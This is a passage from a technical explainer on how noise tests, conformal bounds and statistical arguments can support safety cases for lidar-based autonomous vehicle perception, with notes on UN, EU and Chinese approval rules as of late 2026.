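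The limit comes from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a limit on new ones. In the simplest form, the tester simulates 1,000 runs, records the largest error in each, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. The 951st is the limit, and the largest error in a new run has at least a 95% probability of staying within it. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution, but the new run has to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

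A single limit for the whole track would be too cautious, because most of the large errors occurred near the corner. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the track into regions and give each its own limit. The regions have to share the 5% chance of failure. With nine regions and equal shares, each gets 0.56%, so its limit is the 996th smallest of 1,000 errors. An optimisation program chooses the boundaries and can divide the 5% unevenly.

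Geng and colleagues used lidar scans with 21 rays and proved with 95% confidence that the car would stay more than 20 cm from the walls for five seconds. The largest distance they could prove was 21.1 cm, compared with 20.0 cm for an earlier method whose limits vary with time. The 1.1 cm gain was small in practice, and the calculation took almost nine days.

The guarantee holds only if the equations for the car's motion, which assume no slipping, are accurate and new runs resemble the simulated calibration runs. If the simulated scans contained no reflections, the bound doesn't cover them, and this proof could fail in the real hallway, as the earlier one did. The confidence level also applies to a single short run. The perception error may exceed its limit in up to 5% of runs, which is a lot for a vehicle that turns thousands of corners. The guarantee doesn't apply when that happens, although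 the car may still be safe.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) check whether a safety proof still applies when conditions change. They collect runs in the new environment and calculate the probability that its perception errors stay within the range the proof assumed. They can then state, for example, with 90% confidence that the vehicle is safe in at least 95% of runs. They tested the method on two simple simulated tasks. A developer would still need enough runs, and those runs would have to represent the conditions the vehicle will meet in the new environment.

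### Steering between tested conditions

A simulation campaign usually tests a few fixed conditions, such as clear air and one density of fog. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) uses bound propagation to cover conditions of intermediate strength. Its networks steer a simulated car in CARLA using only camera images, so the results don't apply directly to lidar.

For 133 places along one of the roads, they rendered the same view in clear conditions and with fog, darkness or low sun. They then blended each pair of images:

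blend = clear + s × (degraded − clear)

For every s from 0 to 1, the proof bounds how far the steering can drift from its clear-weather value, and averages the drift over the route.

To decide how much drift is too much, they used the distance that a steady steering error moves the car sideways:

y = v² × T² × δ / (2L)

where v is the speed, T is how long the error lasts, δ is the steering error in radians, and L is the distance between the axles. The car had 67 cm to spare on each side of its lane. At 8.9 m/s and with T set to 1.85 seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up all of it.

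On an urban road, the network trained only on clear images gave these results, with the drift in multiples of that limit:

| Condition | Drift at full strength | Worst strength (s) | Drift at worst strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 0.41 | 1.01 |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 0.60 | 1.87 |

A check at full strength alone would have passed both cases. Ghalan and colleagues found the worst case at an intermediate strength each time but haven't yet driven the simulated car at those strengths. The fog result is also marginal, because reducing T by 1% would bring the drift back within the limit.

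The car left its lane on every full-strength lap, in both fog and low sun, even though the calculated drift at full strength was well within the limit. Ghalan and colleagues attribute these failures to the intermediate strengths, but those laps used full strength throughout. More likely, averaging over the route hid large errors in particular places, or the car drifted to positions where the recorded images no longer matched its view.

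The proofs agreed with the simulated drives in 10 of the 12 cases with degraded images. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane but the proof failed because it allowed the strength of the degradation to vary from place to place. The car never left its lane in a certified case, although in one it used the entire 67 cm.

Blended images don't reproduce intermediate fog, although the proof assumes that they resemble real intermediate conditions. If full-strength fog hides 50% of an object's contrast at 20 m and 88% at 60 m, a half-strength blend hides 25% and 44%. Real fog that hides 25% at 20 m would hide 58% at 60 m, so the blend makes distant objects too clear.

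Blending would work even less well for lidar. Along one ray, the lidar might measure 1 m to a wall in one scan but get no echo in the other and record its maximum range of 5 m. Blending the two scans equally would put a point at 3 m, where there is nothing to reflect the light.

### A simpler detector as a check

A developer can check a neural network's output with a simpler algorithm instead of verifying the network itself. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) derived strict limits on what a conventional lidar algorithm can detect. The algorithm uses geometry to remove the ground from a scan, then groups the remaining points into obstacles. They describe such an analysis as not yet possible for neural networks.

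*Perception Simplex* (2022) runs this kind of algorithm alongside the vehicle's main detector. If the simpler algorithm finds an obstacle that the main detector missed, the software checks whether the vehicle and the obstacle could collide within the time the vehicle needs to stop. This check catches the consecutive misses that matter most in the braking example and ignores harmless ones.

The check requires the detector only to find an obstacle, not to recognise it. The check still assumes that the obstacle produces enough lidar points. The simpler algorithm, too, would miss an obstacle whose shiny surface returns no light.

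## What a noise test can support in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its operational design domain. Its main claim might be that the vehicle is at least as safe as a careful human driver, and many smaller claims support it. A noise test can support one of these smaller claims, for example that the detector rarely misses a stopped car while the lidar's errors stay below a stated limit. How much support the test gives depends first on the number of independent trials.

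### What a test with no failures shows

Suppose a detector fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

KITTI's validation set has 3,769 scans. If a detector passed all of them and each scan were an independent trial, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 / 3,769 = 0.0008 per scan at 95% confidence, or about 29 failures an hour at ten scans a second. With n scans, this upper limit rises from 3 / n with no failures to 4.7 / n after one, 10.5 / n after five and 17 / n after ten.

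Twenty-nine isolated misses an hour might do no harm, because a tracker can bridge them. Two runs of 14 misses give almost the same total, but in the earlier example a single run of 14 ended in a crash. A better unit for a trial is therefore the encounter, meaning one approach to one object. The detector fails an encounter if it misses the object for so long that the vehicle can no longer stop.

Counting encounters rather than frames also avoids most of the problem that neighbouring scans are not independent. If the 6,000 labelled frames in the nuScenes validation set are equivalent to only 470 independent ones, as in the earlier example, the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures is roughly 0.006 per frame instead of 0.0005.

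Repeated noise draws are even easier to mistake for new evidence, but they add no new cars or pedestrians to the test. Running every KITTI scan with 100 random seeds gives 376,900 results, for which the formula would seem to limit the failure rate to 0.3 an hour. Suppose that one scene in 1,000 contains a vehicle that the detector always misses, perhaps because it is black. A test of 150 scenes has an 86% chance of including no such vehicle, even with 100 noise draws on each scene. More draws give a better estimate of how often noise causes a failure in the recorded scenes, but estimating how often difficult scenes occur on the road requires more scenes.

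### The mileage argument

The most direct way to show that a vehicle is safe is to drive it until the accident statistics are convincing. Fatal accidents are so rare that this takes a very long distance. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation for a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million km. To show at a 5% significance level that a self-driving vehicle has a lower fatal accident rate, its developer would need about 6.62 billion test kilometres.

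The 3 / n formula gives a lower figure, about 2 billion km without a fatal accident. But even a vehicle twice as safe as human drivers would usually fail that test, with only a 22% chance of covering the distance without a fatal accident. Over 6.62 billion km, human drivers would have ten fatal accidents on average and the safer vehicle would have five. A count of four or fewer would be convincing, since human drivers would have so few only 3% of the time, but the safer vehicle would have that few only 44% of the time.

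A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving day and night at 100 km/h would take seven and a half years to cover 6.62 billion km. Its developer would presumably change the software many times in those years, and would have to argue each time that the earlier kilometres still counted as evidence for the new version.

A footnote in the European Commission's approval rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. This is similar to the motorway figure, which is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ fatal accidents per hour at 100 km/h. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death.

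The usual reply is that a developer can combine several kinds of evidence. Ghalan and colleagues cite Koopman and Wagner, who argued in 2018 that tests of whole vehicles can't provide enough confidence on their own. One way to combine evidence is to split the risk into factors. Suppose that a vehicle meets one object an hour for which it has to brake, and that:

- the lidar detector fails in 1 of every 1,000 such encounters;
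- the cameras and radar also fail in 1 of every 100 of those cases;
- 1 in 100 of the resulting collisions kills someone.

The product is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour. By the 3 / n formula, supporting the first factor requires 3,000 encounters without a failure. Supporting the second requires 300 cases in which the lidar detector failed and the other sensors didn't. Accident records could supply the third. Estimating the factors separately requires far less data than the 30 million hours of driving needed to test the overall rate directly.

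The saving is real, but each factor has to be measured under the right conditions. The camera's failure rate must come from encounters where the lidar has already failed, not from ordinary encounters.

Near misses are more common than accidents, so they can also supplement the accident count. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a European Commission paper of October 2026 that used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision.

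Such indicators can fail to reveal lidar errors, though, because a self-driving vehicle normally calculates these distances from its own detections. If the detector misses a car altogether, the software may record an empty road instead of a near miss.

### Weighting failures by exposure

A noise sweep measures how often the detector fails at each noise level. To estimate the risk on the road, the tester also needs to know how often each level occurs there. If level i makes up a share wᵢ of all encounters and the detector fails in a fraction fᵢ of encounters at that level, then

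failure rate = sum of wᵢ × fᵢ

Suppose a tester runs 3,000 independent encounters at each of four noise levels, given as multiples of the data-sheet noise. The last two columns show how many failures per million road encounters each level contributes to the total. One uses the observed failure rate and the other its 95% upper limit.

| Noise level | Share of encounters | Failures in 3,000 | Contribution, observed rate | Contribution, upper limit |
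|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 95% | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| 2× | 4% | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 4× | 0.9% | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| 8× | 0.1% | 300 | 100 | 109 |
| Total | 100% | | 118 | 1,135 |

The heaviest noise occurs in only one encounter in 1,000 but accounts for 85% of the observed failures. If it actually occurred in three encounters in 1,000, the total would rise from 118 to about 318 failures per million encounters. The accuracy curve would stay the same, because how often the heaviest noise occurs depends on the weather, the streets and the condition of the sensor. An unweighted average over the four noise levels would give about 25,500 failures per million encounters, more than 200 times the weighted figure.

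By contrast, most of the upper limit comes from ordinary noise (1×), where the detector never failed, because 3,000 encounters are too few to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. More tests at 8× would barely lower the limit, but another 27,000 encounters at 1× would cut that level's contribution from 950 to 95 if the detector still never failed.

Adding up four 95% limits guarantees only 80% confidence in the total, since each limit has a 5% chance of being too low. Using 98.75% limits raises the guaranteed confidence to 95%. For a level with no failures, the limit is then 4.4 / n.

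The shares are hard to measure. Weather records show how often fog occurs, but not how many objects a vehicle meets in it. Noise also varies from place to place. Retroreflective signs and barricades may make nearby readings noisier, so roadworks could change the noise distribution along a route. A fleet can estimate the shares by measuring the scatter of lidar points on walls and other flat surfaces as it drives.

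Noise may also make each encounter more dangerous. Rain, for example, both adds lidar errors and lengthens braking distances. The tester should therefore define failure separately for each condition, using the wet-road stopping distance for the noise levels that occur in rain.

### Sensors that fail together

If a lidar detector and a camera detector each fail in one encounter in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail in one encounter in a million. But if a tenth of the lidar failures happen in fog or spray that also makes the camera detector fail, both fail in at least one encounter in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

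A sweep that degrades only the lidar can't show how a detector performs when the camera degrades too. It would have favoured the lidar-camera fusion detector Focals Conv, for example, which fell far behind a lidar-only detector once simulated fog affected both sensors.

To measure how often the lidar and the other sensors fail together, the tester should check whether the other sensors found the object at the moments when the lidar detector failed. Simulated noise can produce many lidar failures, but the camera images must show the conditions that would cause that noise. If simulated fog is added only to the lidar data from a sunny recording, the camera still has a clear view and looks like a better backup than it is.

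### When the curve expires

An accuracy curve applies only to the combination of sensor, firmware and detector that was tested. A firmware update can change the noise on the same hardware. If an update lowered the lidar's detection threshold to extend its range, the lidar would produce more spurious returns, and a sweep based on the old rate would no longer apply.

Retraining the detector is just as serious a change. Separately trained copies of a network can react differently to noise, so a new version could match the old one's score on clean data and still lose far more accuracy as the noise grows.

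Sensors also age, and the European Commission requires manufacturers to have processes for managing the wear of components, "especially for sensors", over the life of the system. If a scratched cover increases the range noise, the old curve may still be correct, but the vehicle now operates at a different point on it, so the exposure weights need updating. Changing the detector requires a new sweep.

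### What the standards and approval rules ask for

According to Ghalan and colleagues, the industry standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned, ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components, and UL 4600 covers autonomous products as a whole. A noise test of a working lidar fits most naturally under ISO 21448. Ghalan and colleagues argue that all three standards rely on developers being able to list the ways a component fails, and that such a list is hardest to make for the best-performing end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into driving commands.

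The United Nations rules are newer. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two versions with a shared technical basis. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the legal difference:

- The UN Regulation is binding in countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The European Union, Japan and South Korea use this system.
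- The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) is a template that each country may turn into national law. The United States, China and Canada belong to this system.

As of early December 2026, the binding version, draft Regulation 185, is not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice (2026), it will become law unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027.

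Other rules have their own timetables:

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since 2022 and since amended; covers uses such as shuttles in a set area and automated parking |
| UN Regulation 185 | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Published in July 2026; applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028 |
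| US federal guidance | Voluntary; comments on an update open until July 2027 |

The dates for China come from GlobalAutoRegs. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that a country that can't adopt the regulation has to give the UN forum its reasons in writing.

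The UN rules require a safety case but don't set a limit on sensor noise. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft GTR contains no quantitative performance requirements. The system has to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance", and the manufacturer has to argue that it does. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely less on strict pass/fail criteria than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service.

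The benchmark is a "competent and careful" human driver. In a proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, this driver is a general concept, and no method of comparison is presumed better than the others. A manufacturer therefore has to choose its own noise limits and defend them.

Regulation 185 affects how a manufacturer should present a noise test. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes several of its paragraphs. The safety case has to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage" (ODD is the operational design domain). Assessors also check whether virtual, track and real-world tests together cover enough to support the claims. A noise sweep fits these requirements well if its levels are chosen from the sensor's measured errors, because levels called "light" and "heavy" would be hard to relate to conditions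 on a real road.

Real-world testing is one of the three kinds of evidence that assessors combine, although mileage alone doesn't show which conditions the vehicle has encountered. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes further than the paragraphs it quotes when it says that under the regulation "miles driven is not evidence".

A safety case that uses a noise simulator also needs evidence about the simulator itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a June 2026 proposal that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. For example, this documentation should mention that the fog model described earlier makes bright road signs vanish at the same distance as black cars.

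The EU regulation is more specific, defining operational safety to include hazards from missed or false detections and from fog, rain and sunlight. The manufacturer sets the boundaries of the operational design domain, and the vehicle has to recognise when it reaches them and bring itself to a safe stop. In the worked example, reliably stopping whenever the noise reached 8× would remove 85% of the observed failures, but the vehicle would have to be able to detect that level of noise in its lidar.

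The 2022 text of the EU's performance requirements sets no limit on lidar noise and no minimum AP, but a tester can get usable timing figures from it. The vehicle must avoid hitting a road user who cuts in front of it if that road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in and the gap wasn't too short. For most vehicles, the minimum gap at a closing speed of 60 km/h is 1.64 seconds. The formula for this gap allows 0.1 seconds to start emergency braking. Under the regulation, the requirements apply "independently of environmental conditions".

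At ten scans a second, 0.72 seconds is seven scans. Suppose that the tracker accepts a new object after three detections and that each scan detects it independently with the same probability:

| Chance of detection in one scan | Chance of fewer than three detections in seven scans |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.02% |
| 70% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 23% |

A drop in recall from 90% to 70% makes late detection about 160 times as likely. An AP curve doesn't show this increase, and the drop might look moderate there. Real misses cluster, so the true rates of late detection would probably be higher, particularly in the first row. A noise test could measure these rates directly by replaying recorded cut-ins at each noise level and counting how often the tracker accepts the object in time.

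Regulators are still working out how to treat systems with no separate detector. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed in October 2026 that the UN group identify the issues raised by end-to-end driving systems, then discuss possible requirements, then amend the rules. Such a system may not output bounding boxes, so a noise test can't count the ones it misses. The test would have to measure changes in steering and braking instead.

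### A model claim

A claim based on a noise test should be narrow enough for someone to prove it wrong. For a vehicle with a lidar that scans ten times a second, it might read:

> In daylight and dry weather, on urban roads with a speed limit of 50 km/h, the detector finds a stopped car in the vehicle's lane while it is still more than 25 m away in at least 999 of every 1,000 approaches. This applies to detector version 4.2 with lidar firmware 2.1, when range noise is between one and two times the data-sheet value.

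With the braking figures used earlier, a vehicle at 50 km/h needs about 22 m to stop, so detecting the car by 25 m leaves enough distance for two more missed scans. The claim does not cover pedestrians or rain, and it gives no accident rate.

The tester replays 4,400 recorded approaches, each to a different stopped car at a different place, at total noise levels of 1, 1.3, 1.7 and 2 times the data-sheet value. The detector finds every car in time at every level. By the 4.4 / n limit, the failure rate is then below 1 in 1,000 at all four levels, with 95% confidence. The recordings already contain the sensor's ordinary noise, so reaching twice the data-sheet value means adding noise of about 1.7 times that value. Otherwise, the test follows the sweep protocol described earlier.

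The calculation also rests on assumptions that the replay can't check. A manufacturer can monitor each of them once the vehicles are on the road:

| Assumption | How to monitor it | What would overturn the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Range noise stays within twice the data-sheet value | Scan a flat wall at the depot every week | A higher value, for that vehicle |
| The noise model includes the errors that matter | Compare errors on walls and road surfaces with the model | Shared errors or missing returns that the model lacks |
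| The recorded cars resemble those on the road | When the vehicle finds a stopped car, check earlier scans and camera images to see whether it should have found it sooner | 16 or more late detections in 10,000 approaches |
| The tested versions are still in use | Record the versions with every safety event | Any change, until the tester repeats the sweep |

The limit of 16 comes from the same kind of calculation as before. At a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, 10,000 approaches would produce ten late detections on average, and 16 or more only 5% of the time. A manufacturer that checks every month will eventually see a false alarm, so it should fix the schedule in advance or use a stricter limit. Sixteen late detections are good evidence against the claim, but a low count is weaker evidence for it because the count leaves out any car that no sensor ever found.

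Another assumption is that the detector does no worse between the four tested levels than at them. This may not hold, since Ghalan and colleagues found the largest steering errors at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun. The tester can check it by replaying some of the approaches at random levels between one and two.

The two-part statements of Peper and colleagues are a useful way to express the remaining uncertainty. For this claim, a manufacturer might be 90% sure that the noise model fits a new city. It should report that figure separately from the failure rate of 1 in 1,000, because a poor fit requires new measurements of the sensor, while a high failure rate requires a better detector. The racing-car proof failed because of a poor fit.

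Even if every assumption holds, the claim covers only a small part of the risk. At one such approach an hour, the claim allows one late detection every 1,000 hours. That rate is 10,000 times the EU's indicative rate of deaths. The rest of the safety case has to show that other sensors, emergency braking and low speeds would prevent deaths after nearly all of those late detections.
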